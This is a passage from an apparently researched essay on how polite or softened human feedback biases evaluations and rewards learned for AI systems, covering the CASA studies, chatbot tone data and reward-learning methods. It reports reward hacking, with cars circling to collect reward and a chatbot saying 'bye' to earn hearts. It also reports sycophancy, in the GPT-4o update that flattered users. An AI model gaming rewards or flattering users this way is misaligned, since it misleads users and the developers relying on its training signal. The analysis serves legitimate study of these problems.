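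Suppose confidential ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the tone of a report equals 5 plus half the confidential rating, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average tone is then 7.5. Reversing the formula turns a tone of 6.5 into a rating of 3, but it also doubles the noise, so the estimates have a typical error of 2 points, the same as guessing 5 for every report.

It is better to fit a line that predicts the judgement from the tone:

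estimated judgement = average judgement + b × (tone − average tone)

Here b is the covariance of tone and judgement divided by the variance of tone. In this example both are 2, so b is 1 and a tone of 6.5 gives an estimate of 4. The typical error falls to 1.4 points, because the line allows for the chance that an unusually cool report is partly noise. More confidential ratings would make the line more precise but would not reduce this error much, because the noise is in the reports.

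Averages are much easier to correct than individual judgements. Suppose there are 10,000 reports and 100 confidential ratings. The average tone of the reports has a sampling error of about 0.01 points, but it is 2.5 points too high. The average of the 100 ratings is unbiased, with an error of 0.2 points. If we use the line to estimate the average judgement behind all 10,000 reports, the error falls to about 0.14 points. Without the reports, we would need 200 confidential ratings to do as well.

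The organisation could also estimate each reviewer's own shift, but a reviewer with only one or two confidential ratings might look kind by chance. A sensible compromise is to average the reviewer's own gap between tone and judgement with the typical gap for all reviewers, giving the reviewer's own gap a weight of

weight = n / (n + noise variance / variance between reviewers)

where n is the number of confidential ratings from that reviewer. If the two variances are equal, one rating gets a weight of a half and four get a weight of four-fifths.

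The sample of confidential ratings has to resemble the reports the organisation wants to correct. If only blunt reviewers agree to take part, the correction will be too small. The sample also has to include enough weak work. In the essay experiment by Benoît and colleagues, evaluators softened their comments mainly on poor essays, so a sample of good essays would suggest that no correction was necessary. The relationship between reports and confidential ratings can also change over time, as it did on the freelance site, so the organisation would have to collect new ratings regularly. Calibration also can't recover the judgements of unhappy reviewers who never wrote a report.

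Candid examples could help train language models as well. Kang and colleagues trained a small model on 338 examples that explained what characters really meant. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 37% to 52%, and to 67% after further training, though it barely improved at describing listeners' reactions in its own words. The explanations were one commentator's interpretations, so a model trained on them can learn that commentator's mistakes. Confidential ratings from the evaluators themselves would be better examples, if the evaluators answer frankly.

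## Are people polite when they evaluate an AI system?

People could soften their criticism of an AI system out of habit, even though a computer has no feelings to hurt. The Dutch supervisors who assessed fictitious residents were polite in half of their criticism, apparently out of the same habit.

### The same-computer experiments

People tend to evaluate someone more kindly when that person asks for the evaluation than when a third party does. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether this also happens when a computer asks about its own performance. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes and repeats the original procedure.

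Thirty Stanford students each had a lesson from a desktop computer. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, then tested them. It told every student they had got 8 of the 12 questions right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 items, using adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair". Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

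The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 compared with 2.5. This resembles compression, and the researchers took it as a sign that students were telling white lies.

These students used computers every day, and the researchers had tried to make the machine seem impersonal. It called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never used language that suggested emotions. Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people respond socially to computers without realising it, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially. They expected even experienced users to respond this way.

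### Why did the replication find no difference?

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers, with a similar spread.

The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations. Heyselaar's results suggest that any extra kindness to the same computer in 2022 was at most about a third of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would still matter, because it is nearly as large as the 0.36 standard deviations by which Benoît and colleagues' evaluators were kinder when an essay's writer would read their comments.

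One possible explanation is that the first experiment overestimated the effect. It had only ten people in each group, and an experiment that small has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the differences it does detect tend to be overestimates. A second experiment by Nass and colleagues found the same pattern, so the effect is less likely to have been entirely luck, but the groups were just as small.

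Heyselaar suggests that the computer was no longer novel. In the early 1990s people used computers mostly for word processing and email, so a computer that commented on their performance would have been strange. But novelty doesn't always produce politeness. In another experiment, 107 German students talked to a humanoid robot for 90 seconds. Then the same robot, a different robot or a tablet asked them to rate the robot they had talked to. Only five of the students had been in a robot experiment before, yet ratings weren't significantly higher when the robot asked about itself. Each group had about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

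Heyselaar also points out that people now expect computers to be connected. Participants may have assumed that the first computer could see what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The averages fit this idea, because both were close to the polite 5.6. If people had just stopped being polite to computers, we might expect both to be near 4.5, the rating the Stanford students gave on the other computer. This is weak evidence, because the two groups lived in different countries 30 years apart. The lesson was about American culture, so students in the Netherlands may really have found it more informative.

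A group answering on paper could have helped, since nobody would expect the computer to see their answers. Heyselaar left this group out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons.

### From desktop computers to chatbots

Neither experiment settles whether people are polite when they evaluate chatbots. The desktop computer followed a script, and participants could do little but answer its questions. A chatbot calls itself "I", responds to criticism and often apologises, so it might prompt politeness that a desktop computer does not.

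Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, expect people to treat chatbots socially because chatbots are still an emerging technology and give stronger social cues. But about two-thirds of the 327 students in their study had extensive or very extensive experience with chatbots. If novelty makes people polite, the effect may have worn off for many of these students.

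A direct test would randomly assign people to rate a chatbot either during the conversation, when the chatbot asks them to, or on a separate form. The chatbot would have to do some of the tasks badly, because satisfied users have no criticism to soften. The experiment would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Experiments like this with current chatbots are hard to find.

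In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) recruited 571 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI interviewer, by voice or text, and then evaluate the experience in a separate survey. Participants rated the AI interview at least as highly as a standard questionnaire. The interviewer never asked for its own rating, so we can't tell whether people would have been kinder if it had. The ratings also came only from people who completed the interview, and those who disliked it most may have given up.

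### How do users talk to chatbots?

Most people don't seem very polite to chatbots in ordinary use. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model labelled the conversations and the researchers saw only the combined results.

| Label | How the user addresses the chatbot | Share |
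|---|---|---|
| Rude | Hostile or dismissive | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands, with no softening or acknowledgement | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual signs of politeness | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", thanks, hedges or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Very apologetic or heavily hedged | 0.4% |

Blunt and neutral users are hard to tell apart because both leave out words like "please". The researchers refined their instructions until the model's labels matched their own on ten sample conversations from another dataset, but they couldn't read the Claude conversations to check the labels there.

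Even if the labels are accurate, blunt requests don't show that people give blunt evaluations. "Summarise this report" contains no opinion of the chatbot's work. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a request threatens the other person's freedom to act, while criticism threatens their good self-image, and people may be careful about only one of these. For example, a diner can order bluntly by saying "The soup" and still be too polite to tell the waiter that it was disappointing, calling it lovely instead.

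Shao and colleagues also classified how users responded to the chatbot's work. Users criticised it and asked for specific changes most often in moderately important tasks, where this was the main response in 18% of conversations. They rejected the work outright in only 1% to 2%. More often, they adapted it, for example by asking for changes. A user who writes "Make it shorter" implies that the draft was too long but doesn't evaluate it. Some users who ran into a problem changed the subject, which is a form of omission if they were dissatisfied.

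People may also be franker when they criticize a chatbot during a task than when they rate it afterwards, because criticism during the task helps them. A user who tells a chatbot that its second paragraph is wrong may get a better one in a few seconds, while filling in a feedback form usually brings no benefit.

Politeness can change during a conversation too. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) gave 1,684 people a series of text-based tasks with an AI system. Participants became less polite over time, apart from a temporary increase at the start of a second task. Their politeness declined faster than in a set of conversations between people, but lasted longer when the AI had a human-like picture. After adjustments for other differences, people who used AI daily were slightly more polite than others, whereas we would expect them to be less polite if politeness depended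 mainly on novelty. The researchers measured politeness from the wording, so the results don't show whether participants' opinions of the AI differed from what they wrote.

### When the tone misleads for other reasons

People can also be harsher to a machine than their opinion of it warrants. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) describes an older study in which users insulted the chatbot Jabberwacky more often and more aggressively than people insult one another. The study concluded that users knew their words were harmless. Some insults to machines are jokes or a way to vent frustration, so a program that treats them as evaluations could infer a bad opinion that the user doesn't hold.

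Lima and Morisseau complain that nobody can tell how common such insults are, because companies do not release users' conversations. The 0.9% in Shao and colleagues' data is a partial answer, because it covers only one company's chatbot. Anthropic had also removed a small share of conversations that broke its usage policies, which may have included some of the most abusive ones.

Sarcasm creates the opposite problem, because the words sound kinder than the opinion. In one of Petrasch and Jucks's scenarios, a chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria is still open. She finds it closed and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants tended to expect the chatbot to notice the sarcasm, even though it had no way of knowing that the cafeteria was closed. They were judging a fictional exchange, so this doesn't show how often users write sarcastic feedback. But a user who expects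 a chatbot to understand sarcasm has little reason to explain it, and a developer who sees only the thank-you message would count the mistake as a success.

### Politeness or encouragement?

People may also praise a machine because they are trying to teach it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. The robot learned by trial and error from the rewards it received. Participants couldn't give it instructions, but could use the mouse at any time to send a reward or punishment from −1 to 1.

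On average, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Most participants already gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, long before the robot behaved correctly, so its later improvement can't explain the pattern. But the researchers didn't report what share of the robot's actions deserved a reward. Even a robot that can't yet bake a cake may often do something useful, such as picking up the flour, so we can't tell how much of the praise was excessive.

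Several participants said the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have felt bad about punishing it, or stopped because it didn't react immediately and punishment seemed to have no effect. They planned to test the last explanation by having the robot undo an action after a punishment. Their follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, also starts from the finding that trainers use the two kinds of feedback differently.

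Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot what to pick up next rather than to evaluate it. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue more generally that psychologists have often assumed that praise and punishment work like any other reward, and that research based on this assumption, including research on robots, has had limited success.

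A polite evaluator wants to avoid embarrassing someone, while an encouraging one wants the next attempt to be better. Suppose a robot's first cake deserves a 2 out of 10 and its second a 4. An encouraging trainer may give the second cake a large reward because it is an improvement, but give nothing to another robot whose latest cake is its fifth to deserve a 6. An algorithm that treats each reward as a measure of quality would then rank the 4 above the 6. In other experiments, trainers stopped rewarding an agent once it seemed to have learned its task.

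An experiment could separate encouragement from politeness by telling half of the trainers that the robot learns from their rewards and the other half that the rewards only record their opinions. If trainers give undeserved rewards to encourage the robot, the second group should give fewer of them. If they are being polite to the robot, both groups should give about the same number.

### The people behind the machine

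People may go easy on an AI system to spare the feelings of those responsible for it, even if they don't care about the computer's feelings. A tester may soften their comments if they know the developer will read them. An employee may praise a disappointing AI tool because their manager chose it. Others have a reason to be harsh, for example if they fear that a good evaluation will help the tool replace them.

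In the experiment with the humanoid robot, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they had thought about the people behind the robot while evaluating it. The average was 2.5 for "the programmer" and 3.3 for "the human behind the machine". Ratings varied a lot, so some participants probably thought about these people a good deal.

The same-computer experiments can't detect this kind of politeness, because participants knew they were in a study whichever computer they used. Any kindness towards the researchers would have raised both averages equally, so Heyselaar's result gives no reason to assume that the 5.7 was a frank rating. To find out, researchers would have to vary who participants thought would read their answers, for instance by telling half that the answers would go to the person who wrote the lesson and half that they would go to an independent tester.

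## How does politeness bias a reward learned from text?

To train an AI system on written feedback, developers have to turn the words into a training signal. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, developed a simple way to do this and tested it in a game where they knew exactly what each person was trying to teach.

### Turning remarks into rewards

In the first experiment, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around the screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher could see what the shapes were worth and sent the learner messages after each round. Both earned a bonus that depended on the learner's score.

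The method extracts two things from each message: how positive it is and what it is about. "Good job" is about the shapes the learner has just collected. "Top left would have been better" is about the shapes in that corner, and "The light-blue squares are high valued" names its subject directly. The method then assumes that

sentiment = (share about feature 1 × value of feature 1) + (share about feature 2 × value of feature 2) + … + noise

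A feature here is a kind of shape, such as light-blue squares. The artificial learner knows the sentiment and the shares, and uses Bayesian regression to estimate the values. It starts with a rough guess for each value and revises the guess after every message. For a first message about a single feature, the new estimate is

estimate = sentiment × variance of the initial guess / (variance of the initial guess + variance of the noise)

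Sumers and colleagues set the initial guess at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise variance at 0.5. The message about light-blue squares had a sentiment of 13, which gives an estimate of 13 × 25/25.5, or 12.7. The learner's estimate therefore stays close to the sentiment of the message, and would do so even if the message were too kind.

In a second experiment, 148 new participants taught one of three artificial learners. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

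| Learner | How it interprets messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Uses the sentiment of the words | 34.7% |
| Neural network | Predicts the values from words and actions, after training on earlier games | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | Adds two assumptions to the literal learner | 42.8% |
| Human | Interprets messages normally | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner assumes that neutral messages are positive. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" when they meant that pink circles were good, so the learner gives such messages a sentiment of 15. It also assumes that features a message doesn't mention are probably not worth collecting. Sumers and colleagues tested both assumptions together, so these scores don't show how much each one helped. The human learners had an advantage because they saw their own score after each round.

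### When neutral words are bad news

The same rule would fail where people use faint praise as criticism. Suppose a developer used the pragmatic learner on reports about hospital residents, and a supervisor wrote that a resident's knowledge "met expectations". If the sentiment program scored this as neutral, the learner would raise the score to 15 and estimate the value of the resident's knowledge at 14.7. If the supervisor's private judgement was −5 on the scale from −10 to 10, that estimate would be almost 20 points too high. The literal learner would estimate 0 and be wrong by 5 points.

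In the Toronto reports, code words such as "solid" were more common for low-rated residents, so a program that treated them all as praise would often be wrong. The literal learner would make many of the same mistakes, because words like "good" are literally positive.

A neutral remark can suggest satisfaction or dissatisfaction, depending on which evaluators tend to write one. Suppose half of all evaluators are satisfied. If 30% of satisfied evaluators and 10% of dissatisfied ones write neutral remarks, a neutral remark has a 75% chance of coming from someone satisfied. If 10% of satisfied evaluators and 40% of dissatisfied ones write them, the chance is 20%. A developer would have to estimate these rates separately for games, hospitals and chatbots.

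The pragmatic learner's second assumption might work better on polite evaluations, because experienced readers of reference letters also treat missing praise as criticism. But the assumption would penalise a resident for every skill the supervisor had no reason to mention.

### How developers use text now

Language models can now interpret feedback without a list of positive and negative words, but some methods still turn the feedback into a score. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to a chatbot's answers, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They removed the unclear replies, scored the rest from 1 to 4 and trained a reward model on about 186,000 examples. It performed about as well as conventional reward models on standard tests, and better on some. With this method, politeness can affect the reward directly, because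 an answer will probably get a 4 if a disappointed user replies "Perfect, thanks!"

WildReward also relabels a neutral message as positive if it is within two turns of a positive message on a similar subject. This added about 12,000 positive examples. Peng and colleagues checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported the assumption behind the relabeling, but with so few cases the error rate remains very uncertain.

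Other methods use feedback to work out what the chatbot should have written. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each word in its original answer:

training signal for a word = ln(probability after seeing the next message / probability before)

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 40% to 10%, the signal is −1.39, and training makes the model less likely to use the word there. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 real conversations raised its win rate on one benchmark from 49.3% to 51.9%. The even smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8 points on the same benchmark but did slightly worse on hard maths and coding prompts.

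This method should handle politely worded requests fairly well, because "Lovely, thank you, but could it perhaps be shorter?" still shows what to change. If the user writes only "Lovely, thank you" and then shortens the text by hand, the model gets no sign of a problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the signal was usually close to zero when users changed the subject, but that the model occasionally treated this as mild approval.

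A third approach keeps the score separate from the text. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question, receives a critique and revises its answer. It then learns to give the better answer without the critique. A separate reward determines how much it learns from each revision, so a critique's politeness can't raise the reward. But if the critic leaves out the main error, the revision may not fix it. The researchers also trained models to predict the critiques, and a model trained this way on polite critiques could learn to make the same kinds of omissions.

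Much of this research uses simulated feedback. Song and colleagues used critiques from an automated judge. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model posing as a customer to write reviews that would help a recommendation system improve its suggestions. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), Cook, Antognini and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to ask for and use feedback in simulated lessons. Practice on maths problems helped the models use feedback on coding problems. Simulated critics may be more or less polite than people, so good results with them don't show that a method can handle human politeness.

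It is also unclear how much users' feedback helps. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a large model rewrote answers, either with the user's feedback or from scratch. A reward model preferred the answers written from scratch, but users might have disagreed, since they know what they asked for.

### Kindness at every step

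If politeness raises every answer's score by the same amount, the gaps between scores don't change. The usual formula for training a reward model on comparisons depends only on those gaps, so the extra kindness doesn't affect the training.

It can matter when an AI system takes many steps and collects a reward at each one:

total reward = total deserved reward + shift × number of steps

Suppose a robot deserves −1 for each step it takes and an extra 10 for reaching the goal. A direct 5-step route then deserves a total of 5, and a wandering 20-step route deserves −10. If a polite trainer adds 2 points at every step, the direct route gets 15 and the wandering route gets 30. Each extra step now adds a point to the total, so the robot scores highest if it keeps wandering and never reaches the goal.

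Knox and Stone found evidence of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 had given more reward than punishment. The researchers then built a reward model for each of the 19 people who had trained the car. When the car was set to maximise its total reward, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. The researchers watched five of these cars, and all five went round in circuits. In every case, the car earned more predicted reward than one that maximised only its next reward.

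The people who trained the car may have been encouraging it rather than being polite to it, but the effect on the total reward is the same. They had also trained a car that considered only immediate rewards, and might have rewarded a more far-sighted one differently. To address this, Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained the same kind of agent that was being tested. The results again favoured short-sighted agents.

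One solution is to make future rewards count for less. If each reward counts for 99% as much as the one a step earlier, earning 0.5 per step forever adds up to 50. At 50%, it adds up to only 1, so a large reward for reaching the goal is more likely to outweigh that total. But a robot that discounts future rewards this heavily needs its trainer to show it what to do at almost every step.

Knox and Stone's later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), tried another solution. The robot starts again after reaching the goal, so finishing no longer cuts off its rewards. In the invented example, the direct route deserves an average of 1 point per step and the long one −0.5. Adding 2 points to each gives 3 and 1.5, so the direct route still scores higher. Knox and Stone found that restarting reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes solved it, but the problem returned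 when the agent updated its estimates mostly for situations close to its current one.

Chatbot training often gives one reward for a whole answer, in which case raising every reward by the same amount is harmless. The increase could matter if developers added up users' reactions over a conversation. If a user politely thanks the chatbot after every message and each thank-you earns a point, the chatbot earns more for solving a problem in six messages than in two.

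### Compressed feedback

If people soften bad news more than good, the text score rises too slowly with the judgement. Halving the slope halves the gap between two answers' text scores. Halving the noise to match takes four times as many comments, because averaging n comments divides the variance of the noise by n. In general, the number of comments needed is proportional to 1/slope². With the slopes from Benoît and colleagues' essay experiment, and equal noise, a developer would need about 2.4 times as many comments to learn as much if they were addressed to the writer than if they were confidential.

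Compression also changes how far training moves a model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before this stage of training:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

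Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers that people judge to be worth 8 and 4, and β is 2. With frank feedback, the trained model gives the better answer 88% of the time. If politeness halves the slope, the gap between the two rewards falls from 4 to 2, and the model gives the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling β would have the same effect, because the formula uses β only to divide the reward.

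The developer could halve β to compensate, but this would also double the effect of noise. If one answer's text score is a point too high by chance, the mistake multiplies that answer's odds by 1.65 when β is 2 and by 2.72 when β is 1.

Some training methods remove a constant shift and uniform compression automatically. Chen and colleagues use a common one that generates several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

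relative reward = (reward − average for the group) / standard deviation of the group

Four answers with rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 get relative rewards of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If politeness compresses the rewards to 6, 7, 8 and 9, the relative rewards stay the same. But one point of noise is now 0.89 standard deviations instead of 0.45, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the gaps between answers but also doubles the noise.

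Compression can be more harmful when people soften only their comments on the worst work, as they did in the essay experiment. Suppose one way of answering a question always produces a 6, while a riskier way produces a 9 half the time and a 1 half the time. The riskier way is worse on average, at 5. But if people describe each 1 as if it were a 5, its average text score is 7, which is higher than the safe way's 6. Training on these comments would teach the AI system to choose the riskier way, even though the comments still rank the individual answers correctly.

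### Crediting the wrong feature

A reward model can learn to value the wrong thing when people comment more kindly on some answers than on others. Suppose people write kinder comments about likeable answers, which raises those answers' text scores by 2 points. A likeable answer that people judge to be a 4 then gets a text score of 6, while a plain answer they judge to be a 5 gets a 5. Under the usual logistic formula, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the likeable answer 73% of the time. With frank comments, it would have predicted 27%.

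Collecting more comments doesn't help, because the average for the likeable answer stays at 6. Suppose an accurate answer deserves 3 points and friendliness deserves none, but people add 2 points to friendly answers out of kindness. Regression will correctly estimate the value of accuracy as 3 and wrongly estimate that of friendliness as 2. A friendly answer that is only half accurate then gets 3.5 points, more than a fully accurate answer that isn't friendly.

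Kindness that varies by evaluator is easier to deal with. As with appraisals, it cancels out when one person compares two answers, but not when each user comments on a different answer, as in WildReward. Peng and colleagues found that reward models improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Adding users can average out individual habits, but not a habit everyone shares, such as going easy on friendly answers.

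Meta's researchers found a reward model that rewarded the wrong feature. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the strongest training received 28% more hearts than the original, but it said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%. It also kept saying goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

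The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues noticed that the reward model was bad at telling true answers from false ones. Hearts are different from polite comments, and some users may sincerely have preferred a cheerful chatbot. But a reward model trained on polite comments could make the same kind of mistake if people were kinder at certain moments or about certain styles.

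Even a few misleading labels can distort a learned reward. Users sometimes complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the final data. Their smaller reward model then preferred a correct refusal in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% without the corrections. However, its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was correct, fell from 97% to 72%. These users were too harsh rather than too kind, but the result suggests that biased feedback on one kind of answer can greatly change how a reward model judges that kind of answer.

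### Complaints that nobody writes

A reward can also be biased because unhappy users say nothing. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and half of them comment, while only a tenth of the 40 dissatisfied users do. There are then 30 positive comments and 4 negative ones, so 88% of the comments are positive. The general formula is

positive comments / negative comments = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (comment rate of satisfied users / comment rate of dissatisfied users)

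In this example, silence multiplies the ratio of positive to negative comments by 5. If it does so for every answer, the order of the answers doesn't change. An answer that satisfied only 50 users would get 83% positive comments and still come second. But suppose the second answer sounds so eager to help that only one in 50 of its dissatisfied users complains. It then gets 25 positive comments and 1 negative one, or 96% positive, and looks better than the first answer even though it satisfied fewer people.

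In real chatbot conversations, by contrast, feedback can be mostly negative. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, Peng and colleagues found that 82% expressed no clear opinion of the answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. So 94% of the messages with a clear opinion were negative. Users may complain more than they praise because a complaint can get a problem fixed.

These counts don't show how many users were satisfied. If 60 in 100 were, then 43% of the dissatisfied users complained, but if 80 in 100 were, then 85% of the dissatisfied users did. The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up and closed the chat.

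### Answers that are hard to criticise

A small bias in the reward can grow when developers optimise for that reward, because training searches for answers with unusually high rewards. These include good answers as well as answers that are just hard to criticise.

Suppose the reward is the judgement plus the amount of softening. The two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 points for the judgement and 1 for the softening. If a developer generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest reward, that answer's reward will typically be about 5.6 points above average, with 4.5 points coming from the judgement and 1.1 from the softening. With frank feedback, the chosen answer would typically have been 5.0 points better than average, so politeness lowers the quality of the chosen answer by about half a point.

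The share of the improvement that comes from softening is

variance of softening / (variance of softening + variance of judgement)

In this example the share is 20%. If the standard deviations were swapped, it would be 80%, and the chosen answer would be only 1.1 points better than average. This could happen as an AI system improves, because its answers may become similar in quality while still differing in how friendly or vulnerable they sound. Further training would then increasingly select for tone.

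We can guess which answers people would find hard to criticise. The Saudi students interviewed by Arafa and Ali made fewer suggestions when a presenter looked nervous, so an AI system that sounds anxious or apologetic might get gentler feedback. A vague answer might also do well, because it contains nothing definite to call wrong. An answer with a well-hidden mistake could earn a high reward too, but that would be because the user missed the mistake, not because they were being polite.

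### Flattery in the other direction

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

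The problem was hard to see in the usual tests. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI wrote in its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

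This shows that rewarding users' approval can contribute to bad behaviour, but it isn't evidence that users were polite. The ratings were button clicks, not written comments. Users who clicked thumbs-up may have sincerely liked the flattery, so frank feedback might have rewarded it too. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it couldn't say how much the ratings had contributed.

Politeness could make sycophancy worse if people find it awkward to criticise a chatbot that has just praised them. To test this, researchers could compare users' comments with confidential ratings of the same answers. If flattering answers do better in the comments than in the ratings, users are probably praising them out of politeness, whereas if they do equally well in both, users really like them.

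Users don't always reward extra flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money, often after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. The ordinary version already flattered users, so people may like some flattery but not more. Training on frank user feedback might therefore stop short of extreme sycophancy.

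### How wrong can the model of the evaluator be?

A developer who treats tone as judgement has a wrong model of how people write. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much such mistakes matter in general for AI systems that infer a reward from people's actions. These systems usually assume that people choose better actions more often.

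Hong and colleagues first show that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of their behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof depends on a contrived case where people's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which the researchers think is unlikely in practice.

Their second result gives a limit on the error under an extra assumption:

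expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the model and real behaviour

The divergence measures how different the two sets of probabilities are, and c measures how sharply people's behaviour distinguishes between possible rewards. Halving the divergence therefore halves the largest possible squared error.

We can apply this to a constant shift by treating the text score as the person's action. Suppose people add 2 points of kindness, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer assumes no kindness. The divergence is 2² / 2 = 2 and c is 1, so the limit is 4. The inferred reward is 2 points too high, which gives a squared error of 4, equal to the limit. Even a partial correction for politeness would help, since assuming 1 point of kindness reduces the squared error to 1.

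A large error in the reward doesn't always lead to bad decisions, however. If evaluators' politeness raises the reward of every answer by the same amount, the best answer still scores highest. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about politeness that varies from answer to answer than about its average level.

Politeness can also break the assumption behind the second result. That result assumes that as the reward rises, the probability of each action can rise to a peak and then fall, but can't fall and then rise. In the earlier poem example, Ann says "amazing" 9% of the time for a poor poem, 4% for a fair one and about 97% for a good one, because she sometimes lies about very bad work. Her probability of saying it falls and then rises, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward will be accurate, although it still could be.

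Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and small errors in the model of these people's behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, the inferred reward became more accurate. These experiments used actions in simple games, so we can't tell from them whether errors about politeness would be equally harmless.

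### Measuring the effect directly

None of these studies measured how much politeness changes a learned reward. The derivations show what could happen if people soften their feedback in certain ways, but not how often people do so when they write to an AI system, or how much worse the trained system becomes.

An experiment could measure both by extending the one proposed earlier for peer review. Participants would rank several answers confidentially, then write comments on them to be read by either the chatbot or an independent tester, chosen at random. The researchers would train one reward model on each set of comments and see which agreed better with the confidential rankings. They would then use each reward model to train a chatbot, and ask new participants to rate the two chatbots' answers confidentially. If the comments written for the chatbot produced the worse system, the difference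 in ratings would show how much softening for that audience had lowered the quality of the answers.

Sumers and colleagues' game is an easier place to start, because the researchers already know how well each learner did. They could check whether teachers' messages to learners who played badly were less negative than the scores warranted. The teachers earned more if the learner improved, so they had a reason to be frank. People with nothing to gain from honesty might soften their feedback more than these teachers did.

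## Which ways of asking get franker evaluations?

Drawing more criticism doesn't show that a new feedback form works, because the criticism may be no more accurate than the praise it replaced. The home-rental site Airbnb ran into this problem when it tried paying guests for reviews.

The experiment ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 655,000 homes that had no reviews yet (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*). If a guest hadn't reviewed their stay after eight or nine days, Airbnb sent them an email. This was an ordinary reminder for half of the homes, chosen at random, and for the rest it also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

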